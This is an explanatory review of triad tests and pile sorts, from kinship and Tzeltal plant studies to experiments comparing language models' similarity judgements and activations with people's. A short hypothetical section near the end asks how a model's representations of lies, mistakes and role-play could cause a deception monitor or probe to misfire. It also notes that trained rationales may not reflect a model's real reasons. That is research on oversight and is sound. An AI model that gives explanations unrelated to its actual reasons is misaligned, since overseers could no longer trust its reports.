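Adding "my" to each term changes the result for one triad. Boster says that most American English speakers who see "grandfather, father, grandson" will pick "father" as the most different. If they see "my grandfather, my father, my grandson", most will pick "my grandson", as Wallace and Atkins's analysis predicts. Boster gives no figures for either version, but the effect is plausible.

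"Grandfather" by itself names a relationship, and "grandson" names the same relationship from the other end. Adding "my" doesn't change what the kin terms mean, but it leads the respondent to compare particular people instead of relationships. My grandfather and my father are both grown men with children, while my grandson is probably a boy, so he is the odd one out.

The two analyses differ in viewpoint in the same way. Pelto had observed that Wallace and Atkins put ego in the middle of the diagram, looking around at relatives, while Romney and D'Andrade's ego seems to look in from outside. Adding "my" puts the respondent in the middle. Both wordings are valid, but each makes some answers more likely, much as asking about colour does on Rossel Island.

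Boster concludes that it matters little which analysis won the original contest. He values Romney and D'Andrade's notation more than the result, because it suits a domain made of relationships. An uncle is an uncle only to his nieces and nephews, and no list of his personal features can express that. D'Andrade later used the notation to write a single expression for the 40 paths that one Chiricahua Apache kin term covers.

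Children's definitions also suggest that people can understand kin terms in both ways. In 1974 Susan Haviland and Eve Clark described three stages. Children first define a brother as a boy. Later they understand that a brother needs another child in the family, and finally that having a brother or sister makes someone a brother or sister too. Adults understand the relationship, but they can still think of a grandson as a boy when a question prompts them to.

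Kronenfeld (2006), in *Issues in the Classification of Kinship Terminologies*, argues that anthropologists often treated analyses with different aims as rivals. One analysis may define kin terms best, while another describes how people use them in thought and action, and researchers should ask how the two fit together. The wording reversal supports this view. If people compare "grandfather" and "grandson" in two ways, depending on the setting, a single similarity score for the pair would be misleading.

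### What a triad test can miss

The number of triads grows quickly. Eight terms require 56, but fifteen require 455, and thirty require 4,060, which is far more than most people would answer carefully. A balanced incomplete design reduces the work by using only some of the triads, chosen so that every pair appears equally often. If each pair is to appear *r* times, the number of triads falls to

r × n(n − 1) / 6

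For fifteen terms with three appearances per pair, this comes to 105.

In *Balanced Designs for Triad Tests*, Burton and Nerlove (1976) tried such designs on nine vegetable names and fifteen English kin terms. Designs in which each pair appeared at least twice gave results close to those from complete sets of triads. Designs with one appearance per pair were unreliable, because the score for a pair such as "uncle" and "nephew" then depends entirely on the third word in their only triad. The two might seem close when that word is "grandfather" but less close when it is "cousin". Unbalanced designs did worse than balanced ones.

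Respondents also have to choose every time, even if they find all three relatives equally different. If half the students choose "father" and half choose "grandson", researchers can't tell from the totals whether two groups are using different schemes or everyone is guessing. They can partly separate these cases by keeping each person's answers and repeating some triads later. Even consistent answers don't show why someone made a choice, since respondents aren't told in what respect the items should differ.

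The choice of items also limits the result. Romney and D'Andrade's students saw only terms for blood relatives, so they could not separate these from relatives by remarriage. Widmer, Romney and Boyd (1999), in *Cognitive aspects of step-terms in American kinship*, included words such as "stepfather" and found that the distinction between blood relatives and step-relatives was crucial to how college students judged similarity. The earlier map was not wrong about its eight terms, but it could not show how important this distinction was.

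Boster also complains that anthropologists who later used the method largely stopped testing their models on separate data. Romney and D'Andrade had derived a model from the vocabulary and tested it with similarity judgements. Others soon began to build their models directly from similarity judgements, and scaling maps and cluster diagrams replaced componential analyses in their articles. A map made from a set of triads will naturally resemble the answers that produced it, so its fit to those answers is weak evidence that the respondents think that way, and the map still needs a test on other data.

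Weller cites such tests, in which distances on these maps predicted how people solved analogies, how quickly they made judgements, and which words they recalled together. This is good evidence that the distances reflect more than the triad task. But to choose between two rival analyses of kinship, researchers would still need a task on which the two predict different answers, and would need to try it with and without "my".

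## Triad tests given to language models

If a respondent has a stable category scheme, different tasks should reveal much the same categories. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues tested this in people and language models by giving both the same tasks (*Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, 2023). As far as they knew, nobody had compared results across tasks within a single model before.

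### Thirty tools and reptiles

Half of the 30 items were tools, such as "hammer", "anvil" and "oilcan". The rest were reptiles and amphibians, such as "cobra", "gecko" and "toad".

The human data came from three tasks. In the first, Belgian students listed features of each item in Dutch, and four raters then judged which features applied to which items. In the second, a version of the triad test, 18 Americans saw a target word and chose which of two other words was closer to it in meaning. They never judged whether the two options were closer to each other than to the target. In the third, ten Americans rated the similarity of all 435 pairs from 1 to 7.

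OpenAI's GPT-3 did all three tasks in English. It listed 580 different features, and the researchers then asked it whether each feature applied to each item. GPT-3's original lists included 786 of the 17,400 item-feature pairs, but it answered yes to 7,845 when asked, so most of the entries in its feature table came from the follow-up questions.

Suresh and colleagues turned each set of answers into a map with similar items close together. To compare two maps, they rotated, shifted and rescaled one to fit the other as closely as possible, then calculated how much of the variation in one map was explained by the other. A score of 1 means the maps have the same shape.

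| Tasks compared | People | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature lists and triads | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Feature lists and ratings | 0.84 | below 0.5 |
| Triads and ratings | 0.72 | below 0.5 |

The human scores are high even though the data came from two languages and were collected about twenty years apart. GPT-3's ratings were the main exception to the pattern in its results. The map from its feature lists explained 89 per cent of the variation in people's ratings but less than half of that in GPT-3's ratings.

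Two open models from Google, FLAN-T5-XXL and FLAN-UL2, did only the triad and rating tasks. FLAN-T5-XXL's ratings did not reliably separate tools from reptiles, and in one triad both models judged "shovel" to be closer to "alligator" than to "spanner". In most comparisons between two models' maps, one map explained at most half of the variation in the other. Asking the models to reason step by step made their maps more like people's, but only some models became more consistent across tasks.

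Suresh and colleagues suggest that people use the same core concepts in every task, while a language model may have no such core because it computes each word's meaning from the surrounding text. The results could also have a simpler explanation, that GPT-3 was bad at giving numerical ratings. The human ratings were pooled from ten people, while GPT-3 apparently rated each pair once. Noise in one task will make its results differ from those of the others even if the respondent uses the same concepts throughout.

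The choice of items probably raised the human scores too. People's maps had a wide gap between tools and reptiles and little structure within each group. If that gap makes up 90 per cent of the spread in two maps, the maps will share about 81 per cent of their variation even if the arrangements within the groups are unrelated. High agreement may therefore mean only that both tasks separated reptiles from tools.

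### Changing the task for newer models

Later studies have varied the task for models newer than GPT-3, mostly small open ones. *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) tested two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and one of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 on 46 round objects. Some were fruits and vegetables and the others were manufactured things such as balls, with a similar range of sizes in both groups. The models judged triads by kind, by size, or without being told what should count as similar.

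Without an instruction, the models sorted mainly by kind. This default is informative because the researchers did not ask for it, but the items varied in only two planned ways, so a preference for a third type of similarity would have been hard to see. Telling the models to use size made their choices more accurate, and prompting worked better than altering the activations. But the maps built from the size judgements matched people's maps poorly, so a model can get most size comparisons right and still arrange the objects differently from people.

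Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, came closer to repeating the earlier comparison. They gave eight open models, each with 7 to 14 billion parameters, two tasks using the same 5,000 English nouns. In the forced-choice task, a model was given a noun and picked the two most related to it from 16 others. In the free-association task, it was given a noun and produced five words of its own. The researchers built a table of similarities from each task and compared both tables with the similarities between the models' activations for the same nouns.

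The average correlation with the activations was 0.43 for forced choice and 0.18 for free association. The difference was especially large for abstract nouns, such as those for feelings. Schiekiera and colleagues attribute the difference to the data each task produces. Forced choice compares every noun with every other, but free association can produce almost any word, so two related nouns may have few answers in common. If they are right, two tasks can give different results even if the model's internal representations stay the same, which makes inconsistent answers weaker evidence that the model lacks a core.

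Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, found evidence of stability inside a model. They showed Meta's Llama 3 70B some worked examples, then gave it descriptions of objects and had it supply the word for each. The similarities among its activations after one example correlated at 0.80 with those after 120 examples. After 24 examples, the correlation was 0.97. But the task stayed the same, so this shows only that the structure survives a change of examples, which is a weaker test than the one Suresh and colleagues gave GPT-3.

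### From choices to dimensions

Thirty items are too few to show much of a category scheme. THINGS, a database of 1,854 everyday objects with photographs, allows about 1.06 billion triads. In *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets*, Hebart and colleagues (2023) published 4.70 million human judgements of which object in a triad was the odd one out. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025), Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave the same triads to ChatGPT-3.5 as object names and descriptions, and to Google's Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 as photographs.

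Du and colleagues analysed the answers with a method called sparse positive similarity embedding (SPoSE), which psychologists had developed for human judgements. SPoSE gives every object a list of weights, one for each dimension. To measure the similarity of two objects, it multiplies their weights on each dimension and adds up the results, written xᵢ·xⱼ. The probability that the respondent treats objects *i* and *j* as the closest pair, leaving *k* as the odd one out, is

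P(i, j) = exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) / [exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) + exp(xᵢ·xₖ) + exp(xⱼ·xₖ)]

Suppose there are two dimensions, "food" and "red". A strawberry has weights (2, 1), a banana (1, 0) and a fire engine (0, 1). The similarities are 2 for strawberry and banana, 1 for strawberry and fire engine, and 0 for banana and fire engine. Under the formula, the fire engine is the odd one out 67 per cent of the time, the banana 24 per cent and the strawberry 9 per cent. Without the "red" dimension, the fire engine's figure would rise to 79 per cent.

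In practice the weights are unknown and the choices are known. SPoSE starts with 100 dimensions of random weights and adjusts them to minimise

L = −Σ log P(the pair the respondent left together) + λ Σ |weights|

The first term rewards weights that make the observed choices probable. The second penalises the total weight, so most objects end up with weights near zero on most dimensions. λ sets the strength of this penalty. No weight may be negative.

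These two restrictions determine the direction of the axes, which the kinship maps did not. Rotating a SPoSE solution would leave the similarities unchanged, but it would usually make some weights negative or increase their total. The axes therefore depend on the investigator's assumption that each object has a few properties, to varying degrees, and none of the rest. This assumption suits properties such as "food" or "red", but if a respondent thought in opposites, such as hot and cold, the model would need two dimensions for each pair.

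Any method of this kind also assumes that similarity behaves in some ways like distance. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) recommends similarity judgements for studying models, but notes that in 1977 the psychologist Amos Tversky disputed this assumption for human judgements. The assumption implies, among other things, that A is as similar to B as B is to A. An odd-one-out task cannot test this because it does not measure the two directions separately.

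### Sixty-six dimensions and their names

Du and colleagues kept 66 dimensions for each model to match the 66 that earlier work had found in the human judgements, although predictions had stopped improving noticeably at about 60. The equal totals are therefore not evidence that people and models make the same number of distinctions.

The next table shows how accurately the dimensions predicted choices not used in the fitting. Guessing would give 33.3 per cent. The ceiling is the best possible accuracy, given that a respondent does not always answer the same triad the same way.

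| Respondent | Choices predicted (per cent) | Estimated ceiling (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 56.7 | 65.1 |
| Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 | 63.4 | 73.8 |
| People | 64.1 | 67.2 |

The dimensions come within about three points of the ceiling for people, but fall eight points short for ChatGPT and ten for Gemini. The models' choices therefore have some regularity that the dimensions do not capture. It might reflect distinctions that do not fit SPoSE's assumptions, or simply a preference for the object listed first. The researchers estimated the models' ceilings by repeating identical prompts, so such a preference would count as consistency.

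Ten of the researchers looked at pictures of the highest-weighted objects on each dimension and labeled it in one or two words. The lead authors then chose the final names, such as "animal-related" and "food-related". They judged 60 of ChatGPT's dimensions and 57 of Gemini's easy to interpret. However, the researchers named ChatGPT's dimensions from photographs, although the model had received only text.

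They also had a newer Gemini model label the dimensions, and its names often agreed with the first set. But it called the "fluffy" dimension "fall/autumn" and the "modern life" dimension "modes of transportation". Both names may fit the objects that score highest on a dimension, so choosing between them would require testing a new object that fits only one.

People and models shared many dimensions. Of ChatGPT's 66 dimensions, 31 correlated above 0.4 with a human one, as did 42 of Gemini's. The models made some finer distinctions than people did. ChatGPT, for example, had separate dimensions for wild animals and livestock, and for frozen treats and hot drinks. People had dimensions for red, white and black that both models lacked. For ChatGPT, this may be weak evidence about its categories, because a definition of an object seldom mentions its colour. It is stronger evidence for Gemini, which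 was given the photographs.

### Answers and activations

A researcher can also run a triad test using a model's activations instead of its answers, by recording the activation for each word and treating the two words with the most similar activations as the closest pair. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2025) did this for 32 open models on 2,539 triads with human answers. As in the tool and reptile study, each triad had a target and two options, so guessing would match the majority of people half the time. The table gives the share of matching choices for five models trained to follow instructions.

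| Model | From activations | From answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.82 | 0.82 |

The smallest models' answers were no better than guesses, although their activations matched human judgments about as well as those of models many times larger. Researchers who looked only at the written answers would have wrongly concluded that these models lacked distinctions that were present in their activations.

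The activation scores are somewhat inflated, since Linhardt and colleagues report the layer that agreed best with people. Equal scores also do not mean that a model's answers and activations agree on every triad. If each matches people on 82 per cent of triads, they could still differ from each other on as many as 36 per cent.

The paper's title comes from a triad with "cat" as the target. Most people judged "meow" closer to "cat" than "rat" was, but the activations of every model that had not been trained to follow instructions favoured "rat". People seem to have matched the words by association and these models by category. Gemma and Qwen also sorted the round objects by category. Neither choice is a mistake, because the question does not specify which type of similarity to use.

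For 48 of the THINGS objects, Du and colleagues compared the similarities derived from a model's answers with those derived from its activations. The two sets correlated at 0.55 in Llama 3.1 and 0.38 in Qwen2-VL, which accepts images. Llama's answers and activations were about equally close to human judgements, but Qwen2-VL's answers were much closer (a correlation of 0.70) than its activations (0.42). However, they took Qwen2-VL's activations from the part that processes images, before the language model that produces the answer. The difference may show what the later layers add, rather than a conflict between the model's representations and its answers.

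Context also affects the activations. Schiekiera and colleagues found that activations had a correlation of 0.46 with forced choice when they recorded each noun inside the instructions for a task, but 0.35 when they averaged the noun's activations over 50 ordinary sentences. Investigators who use activations still have to choose the layer and the surrounding text, and these choices can change the result much as the wording of a question can.

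For each model, they also averaged the similarities in the activations of the other seven models, and this average correlated at 0.74 with the similarities in the model's own activations. It predicted them much better than the model's own answers did. Adding the forced-choice answers to a prediction that already used the other models improved it by only about two percentage points. The answers seem to reveal mostly what similar models have in common, and only a little of what is specific to one model.

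### Dimensions that only one model has

Categories peculiar to one model may matter most to an overseer, because people are less likely to have words for them. The best evidence on such categories comes from image models. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) recorded the activations of 162 models for 22,248 THINGS photographs. They reduced each model's similarities between photographs to 50 non-negative dimensions, then scored every dimension by how consistently it reappeared in the other models.

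Paid raters looked at the top 64 images for each of 1,059 representative dimensions and said whether the images had a concept, an appearance, both or neither in common. They chose "neither" for 78 per cent of the least shared dimensions and 4 per cent of the most shared. The most shared dimensions mostly grouped objects by concept, such as animals or food.

Mahner and colleagues measured how much each dimension contributed to reconstructing its model's similarities, and found almost no relation between this contribution and how widely models shared the dimension. Rarely shared dimensions mattered about as much as common ones, which suggests that the uninterpretable dimensions are not just noise. Some may still be by-products of the mathematical method, and image models may differ from language models in this respect. Even so, a researcher who keeps only the dimensions that people can name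 would discard much of what distinguishes one model from another.

### When agreement with people is the goal

Much of this work treats human choices as the right answers, and the resulting agreement scores can miss a model's own way of sorting. In *Human and machine perception of material similarities*, OpenAI's GPT-4o agreed with people on 47 per cent of triads of materials. A map fitted to GPT-4o's choices matched them more closely than a map fitted to people's choices matched theirs, and six dimensions were enough to account for the model's choices. GPT-4o thus had a consistent way of sorting materials that differed from the human one.

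Other researchers train models to match human choices more closely. Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, trained an image model on human choices until it predicted 61.7 per cent of them, against a ceiling of 66.67 per cent, then used that model to train others. E, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, also fine-tuned versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL to explain their choices. For each triad, they found which of the 66 human dimensions had most influenced the human choice, had a language model write a rationale based on that dimension, and trained Qwen3-VL to produce the rationale before its answer. The resulting models matched people's choices on 56 to 57 per cent of 453,642 new triads.

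This training may make models easier to work with, but it makes triads less useful for learning about them. Afterward, a model may cite a human dimension because it has learned to write that kind of explanation, whether or not the dimension influenced its choice.

The items also limit what an overseer can learn from these studies. The psychologists who assembled THINGS chose objects that people know and can picture, and even the 5,000 nouns are common English words. A model could agree with people about strawberries and fire engines and still divide dishonest behaviour into unfamiliar categories.

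### An illustration: three false statements

The following triad is hypothetical, and the table lists possible results. All three items involve the false statement "This car has never been in a crash."

- **A lie:** a dealer says it to a buyer, knowing that it is false.
- **A mistake:** a dealer says it to a buyer after misreading the car's records.
- **A role-played falsehood:** an actor says it on stage about a car that the whole audience knows is a wreck.

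| Odd one out | Pair left together | A distinction that would explain the choice |
|---|---|---|
| The role-played falsehood | Lie and mistake | Whether the listener is likely to be misled |
| The mistake | Lie and role-played falsehood | Whether the speaker knows the statement is false |
| The lie | Mistake and role-played falsehood | Whether the speaker intends to deceive |

If a model's activations group lies with role-play, a monitor for deception would be more likely to raise the false alarms about fiction described earlier. If they group lies with mistakes, a probe trained on lies might flag honest errors.

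A single choice would prove little, since the model might pick the actor only because the other two items mention a dealer. The researcher would have to repeat the triad with other speakers and settings. They should also vary the question, because "Which statement is most different?" and "Which speaker is most different?" might produce different answers, just as adding "my" changed the answers for kin terms.

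A fourth item would help distinguish between the explanations. Suppose a dealer truthfully says that the car passed its last inspection, hoping the buyer will infer that it has never crashed. If this misleading truth is put in a triad with the lie and the mistake, a model that sorts by intent should pick the mistake as the odd one out, while a model that sorts by whether the words are false should pick the misleading truth.

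The researcher could compare the model's answers with its activations for the same descriptions. But both would show how the model classifies other people's statements, and it may represent its own statements differently. For a test closer to how a monitor would be used, the researcher could record activations while the model itself lied, made a mistake or played a part, and check which two of the three sets of activations were most alike.

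## Tzeltal plant names: pile sorts and categories without names

A triad test needs a short list of items, but people who live among plants may have names for hundreds of them. One speaker of Tzeltal, the Mayan language whose colour words Berlin had learned, placed 166 kinds of plant directly under the word for "tree". Testing every set of three would take 748,660 triads. Tzeltal had few names for dividing the list further, because 138 of the 166 kinds had no named kinds inside them and the other 28 had between two and seven each. In *Covert Categories and Folk Taxonomies*, Berlin, Breedlove and Raven (1968) asked whether Tzeltal speakers grouped these plants in ways they had no words for. Keesing had argued that people make such distinctions, but the three researchers doubted that anyone had collected enough evidence.

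Four words ("tree", "vine", "grass" and "herb") covered about 80 per cent of Tzeltal plant names. Cacti, bamboos and some other unusual plants fell outside all four. Two informants used a compound of "tree" and "vine" for plants in general, but most said it meant a forest. Named groups of intermediate size, such as "oak", were rare. An analyst who relied on names alone could only list the trees in an arbitrary order, such as alphabetical, and could not show that any two were more alike than the rest.

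### Sorting slips of paper

The first clues came while Tzeltal informants were helping the team collect some 10,000 plant specimens. The informants often remarked that certain plants "go together" or "are companions". To study this systematically, the researchers used a pile sort, in which they wrote plant names on slips of paper and asked which ones belonged together.

Informants practised on a mixture of plant and animal names, then on plants from different major classes, such as two trees and a herb. Once they understood the task, they received all the names directly under one class, such as "vine", and put the names of similar plants in the same pile. Berlin and colleagues describe the resulting groups as highly reliable but give no figures.

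Pile sorting is still common. *The Benefits of Using Cultural Domain Analysis in Applied Anthropology* (Dengah, Brewis and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers often start by asking people to list everything they can think of in a domain, then put the items on cards for sorting. Pictures can replace words for people who do not read. With many respondents, researchers can measure how similar two items are by counting the people who put them in the same pile. Respondents have more freedom than in a triad test, because they choose how many piles to make and can leave an item by itself.

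The practice rounds reduced that freedom. The researchers had a right answer in mind, since they write that informants grouped the plant and animal names "correctly". An informant who might have put a tree with the animal that eats its fruit could learn from these rounds that the researchers wanted groups based on kind. The later piles are therefore good evidence of which plants Tzeltal speakers consider similar in kind, but weaker evidence that they usually group plants that way.

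### Five gourds and squashes

One informant's pile of vines contained *bohč* (large gourd), *cu* (bottle gourd), *mayil* (perennial squash), *c'ol* (squash) and *č'um* (pumpkin). Five names make only ten triads, so the researchers could test them all. They scored the pairs as in the kinship study.

| Triad | Odd one out | Pair left together |
|---|---|---|
| large gourd, bottle gourd, squash | squash | large gourd, bottle gourd |
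| large gourd, bottle gourd, pumpkin | pumpkin | large gourd, bottle gourd |
| large gourd, bottle gourd, perennial squash | perennial squash | large gourd, bottle gourd |
| large gourd, squash, pumpkin | large gourd | squash, pumpkin |
| large gourd, squash, perennial squash | large gourd | squash, perennial squash |
| large gourd, pumpkin, perennial squash | large gourd | pumpkin, perennial squash |
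| bottle gourd, squash, pumpkin | bottle gourd | squash, pumpkin |
| bottle gourd, squash, perennial squash | bottle gourd | squash, perennial squash |
| bottle gourd, pumpkin, perennial squash | bottle gourd | pumpkin, perennial squash |
| squash, pumpkin, perennial squash | perennial squash | squash, pumpkin |

The informant also built a key, like those botanists use to identify plants. This meant dividing the five names in two, stating the difference, and dividing again until each name stood alone. The key had this structure:

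- **All five:** creeping vines with large leaves and similar fruits and flowers
  - **Hairy vines**
    - Disk-shaped fruit: large gourd
    - Elongated fruit: bottle gourd
  - **Spiny vines**
    - Dark leaves: perennial squash
    - Pale leaves
      - White flesh: squash
      - Yellow flesh: pumpkin

The last task was paired comparison. For each of the ten pairs, the informant described every similarity and difference that seemed relevant. The researchers converted the answers into seven features, including stem texture, flower colour and fruit size, and counted how many each pair shared. Only six features applied to pairs that included a gourd, because flesh colour was not relevant to gourds.

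| Pair | Times left together, out of 3 | Features shared |
|---|---|---|
| large gourd, bottle gourd | 3 | 5 of 6 |
| squash, pumpkin | 3 | 5 of 7 |
| squash, perennial squash | 2 | 4 of 7 |
| pumpkin, perennial squash | 2 | 3 of 7 |
| bottle gourd, perennial squash | 0 | 2 of 6 |
| large gourd, perennial squash | 0 | 1 of 6 |
| large gourd, squash | 0 | 1 of 6 |
| large gourd, pumpkin | 0 | 1 of 6 |
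| bottle gourd, squash | 0 | 0 of 6 |
| bottle gourd, pumpkin | 0 | 0 of 6 |

All three tasks imply the same hierarchy. The two gourds form one branch and the other three plants form another, with squash and pumpkin closest to each other. This gives four unnamed groups between the word "vine" and the five plant names: all five plants, the gourds, the three squashes (counting the pumpkin), and the squash–pumpkin pair. Berlin and colleagues call these covert categories, and they came to believe that there were at least thirty of them within "tree".

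The tree also fits the botanical classification well. Both gourds belong to one species, *Lagenaria siceraria*, and the other plants are three species of the genus *Cucurbita*. The researchers labelled the unnamed groups in their diagram in botanical Latin, which is convenient for botanists but makes the groups look like scientific categories. The informant had described them by hairy stems and pale leaves.

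### What agreement between the tasks proves

The informant's answers to the triads fit a complete binary tree, in which every group divides into two. Ten triads with three possible answers each allow 59,049 sets of answers, and only 105 of these fit such a tree. Someone answering at random would produce one of those sets about once in 560 attempts, so the informant almost certainly had a consistent way of comparing these plants.

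The key is weaker evidence of a hierarchy, since it is the kind of task that Ellen criticised for always producing one. It could still have produced any of the 105 trees, so its match with the triads is informative. But the same person did all the tasks, and could have remembered earlier answers or kept the same few features in mind throughout. The tasks also disagree about leaf colour. In the key, the perennial squash has dark leaves and the squash and pumpkin have pale ones, while the features from the paired comparisons reverse these colours. This may be a slip in the notation. If not, the informant's groups were more stable than the reasons given for them.

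Berlin and colleagues chose this informant as an illustration and say that others produced similar classifications. But some other informants recognised kinds of gourd beyond these five.

The researchers also trained all the informants. The tasks required reading Tzeltal, so the researchers devised a practical spelling system, taught it, and made sure the informants understood each exercise. Critics feared that the training would affect the results. Berlin and colleagues took the concern seriously, but answered that without training, informants could not convey many of their intuitions to a researcher. That is a fair defence of teaching people to read the slips, but it is less convincing for the sorting practice, which could also have taught them what kind of intuition the researchers valued.

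People can sort things into orderly groups that they did not have before. Boster asked American undergraduates who knew nothing about South American birds to sort preserved specimens. Their groups agreed considerably with those of scientists and of the Awajún and Wambis, two Amazonian peoples who know the birds well. The undergraduates had no categories for these species, so they must have relied on visible resemblances. A consistent sort may therefore reflect what a respondent can notice during the task rather than a category the respondent already had. This explanation is less likely for the Tzeltal informants, who sorted only names and had to remember what the plants were like, but it is still possible.

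People can also agree for different reasons. In Boster's example, three people see a gull, a jay and a cardinal, and all pick the gull as the odd one out. One notices its webbed feet, another its long beak, and the third its lack of a crest. Boster and D'Andrade later compared the bird sorts with 16 measurements of each specimen's size and colour, and found that, for those birds at least, the different groups of people had relied on much the same features.

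The best evidence for covert categories comes from outside the tasks, as with the informants' unprompted remarks about "companions". Grammar can also provide such evidence. Ross and Medin report in *Ethnography and Experiments* that Tzotzil, a neighbouring Mayan language, has no word for "plant", but its speakers mark plants in conversation with classifiers, grammatical elements that indicate what kind of thing they are talking about. Tzotzil speakers therefore distinguish plants as a class even when nobody has asked them to sort anything.

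Berlin and colleagues also had a theoretical reason to expect unnamed groups. Anthony Wallace, who co-wrote the rival kinship analysis, had proposed that a folk classification needs no more than six yes-or-no distinctions, enough for 64 kinds. The 166 kinds of tree exceed this limit if they form a single contrast set, but not if speakers first divide them into smaller groups. This argument gives some support to covert categories in general but does not help identify any particular one.

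### Successive pile sorts

In an ordinary pile sort, the respondent decides when to stop, whereas a successive pile sort continues until it has produced a complete tree. The respondent makes piles freely, then joins the two most similar piles and repeats this until only one is left. The researcher then restores the original piles, and the respondent splits them step by step until every item is alone.

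Boster recommends the method because names capture so little of what people notice. A complete binary tree of 512 everyday kinds of living thing would contain 511 larger groups, but languages typically have names for at most ten at the level of "tree" or "bird". Boster asks what happened to the other 501 and argues that similarity judgements can recover distinctions that a list of names would miss.

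However, the procedure would produce 511 groups whatever the respondent thought. Someone who saw three equally different kinds of bird would still have to join two of them first, and the finished tree would show that pair as closer. The number of branches therefore doesn't show how many categories a person has. A branch is more credible if the same person makes it again on another day, or if many people make it independently.

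*The Ethnographic Explorer* (2024), a guide to a related exercise, takes a more cautious approach. It has respondents repeatedly divide cards into two piles, but advises interviewers not to force a split when someone sees no important difference, and to record that no further difference was found. The resulting tree is incomplete, but it shows where the respondent's distinctions end.

### One set of data, two conclusions

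The results of a sort also depend on what the researcher counts as one category. Boster describes how Berlin, Breedlove and Raven changed their minds about whether Tzeltal plant categories match botanical species, even though their data were essentially the same.

In 1966, their rule was to count every named kind that contained no smaller named kind. They applied it to 200 Tzeltal categories and found that 41 per cent covered more than one botanical species, 34 per cent matched exactly one, and 25 per cent covered only part of one. They concluded that there was no predictable correspondence between Tzeltal categories and botanical species. Tzeltal speakers seemed to make fine distinctions among crops and other useful plants, and coarse ones among plants with little economic importance.

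By 1973, they had introduced ranks. The most important was the generic, which includes everyday kinds such as "oak", "pine" and "robin". Life forms, such as "tree" and "bird", ranked above generics, and specifics, such as "white pine", ranked below them. The name of a specific usually adds a modifier to the generic name. The researchers now reported that folk classifications around the world had the same few ranks, and that their generics corresponded much more closely to scientific categories.

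Corn shows how the change of unit affected the comparison. Sweet corn, popcorn and dent corn all belong to one species. The 1966 rule counts them as three categories, none of which matches the species. Under the 1973 rules, they are subdivisions of a single generic, "corn", which matches it exactly. But the new unit did not guarantee a match. The team had earlier listed four Tzeltal names for *Lagenaria siceraria*, two of which added a modifier to *bohč*. Merging those two still leaves three generics for one species.

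The new units depended on complicated rules about names that had exceptions. "Dog" contains "hound", "setter" and "terrier", which contain "basset hound", "Irish setter" and "Jack Russell terrier". The rules would make "dog" a life form like "tree", but it is plainly an everyday kind like "oak". The 1973 account allowed for unnamed groups between life forms and generics but called them very rare, which is hard to reconcile with the thirty or more that the same researchers had found among Tzeltal trees.

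Both conclusions can be right, because they answer different questions. The finest named divisions of Tzeltal plants often do not match species, while the everyday kinds match better. People also refer to everyday kinds most often, and children learn them first, so there are reasons to focus on them apart from botany. Stringer (2024), in *Folkbiology in Endangered Languages*, similarly rejects the choice between universal and culturally relative classification. He argues that people share groupings based mostly on visual perception, while their languages differ in what the names express.

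### "How would a fool do it?"

A respondent may know several ways to sort the same things. Atran, Medin and Ross (2004) note that a single culture can classify living things for different purposes, such as by whether they are edible or whether they are wild. If the instructions do not specify a purpose, respondents have to guess what the researcher wants.

Michael Cole, Joseph Glick and their colleagues studied the Kpelle of Liberia, whose children were moving between village farms and schools modelled on American ones (Cole, Gay and colleagues, 1971, *The Cultural Context of Learning and Thinking*). In a well-known story from this research, as Shields (2008) retells it, the researchers wanted Kpelle participants to sort objects by kind, but they sorted by function. They put a potato with a knife, because a knife cuts potatoes, and explained that a wise man would do it this way. When the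 researchers finally asked how a fool would do it, the participants immediately sorted the objects into the categories the researchers had expected.

The story is an anecdote, with no figures for how many people took part or how many answered this way. But it shows how a researcher who stopped after the first sort might have wrongly concluded that these people could not group things by kind. They evidently could, but thought it was a foolish way to sort a potato and a knife. Cole and Scribner (1974) similarly advised researchers who use logic problems to find out how people understand the task before drawing conclusions about how they reason.

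### Fish experts in Wisconsin

In *Folkbiology of Freshwater Fish*, Medin, Ross and colleagues examined the problem with a series of controlled tasks. They compared 16 fish experts from the Menominee, a Native American people in Wisconsin, with 16 European-American experts from the same area (the "majority culture"). Experts in both groups had fished for about four decades on average, in similar ways and for mostly the same species. The Menominee experts placed more importance on fishing for food, and the majority-culture experts on fishing for sport.

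Each expert received cards with the names of up to 44 local fish, leaving out any they did not know, and grouped those that "go together by nature". The researchers chose this wording because in earlier studies most people asked "Similar in what respects?" when told to sort by similarity. Only undergraduates had no trouble with that instruction. The experts then combined their piles into larger groups and split them into smaller ones for as long as they found this meaningful, giving a reason for each group.

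The Menominee and majority-culture experts' sorts had much in common, but the experts gave very different reasons for them. Menominee experts gave ecological reasons, such as living in rivers or feeding on the bottom, for 40 per cent of their groups, compared with 6 per cent for majority-culture experts. Majority-culture experts more often cited biological families or physical form (62 per cent, against 33 per cent). Twelve majority-culture experts described at least one group as undesirable or "garbage" fish, compared with five Menominee experts.

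The experts' reasons were also a useful check on the maps that Medin and colleagues made from the sorts. In both groups' maps, one dimension correlated with fish size, but no expert had mentioned size as a reason. The correlation probably arose because bait fish are small and game fish are large. A researcher who saw only the maps might have called that dimension "size".

Four of the Menominee experts declined to build a hierarchy, most of them after sorting the fish by habitat or other ecological relations. This makes sense, because habitats cut across biological families and do not have to form groups within groups. A successive pile sort would have required these four to produce a tree, and the result would not have shown that they did not think of the fish as a hierarchy.

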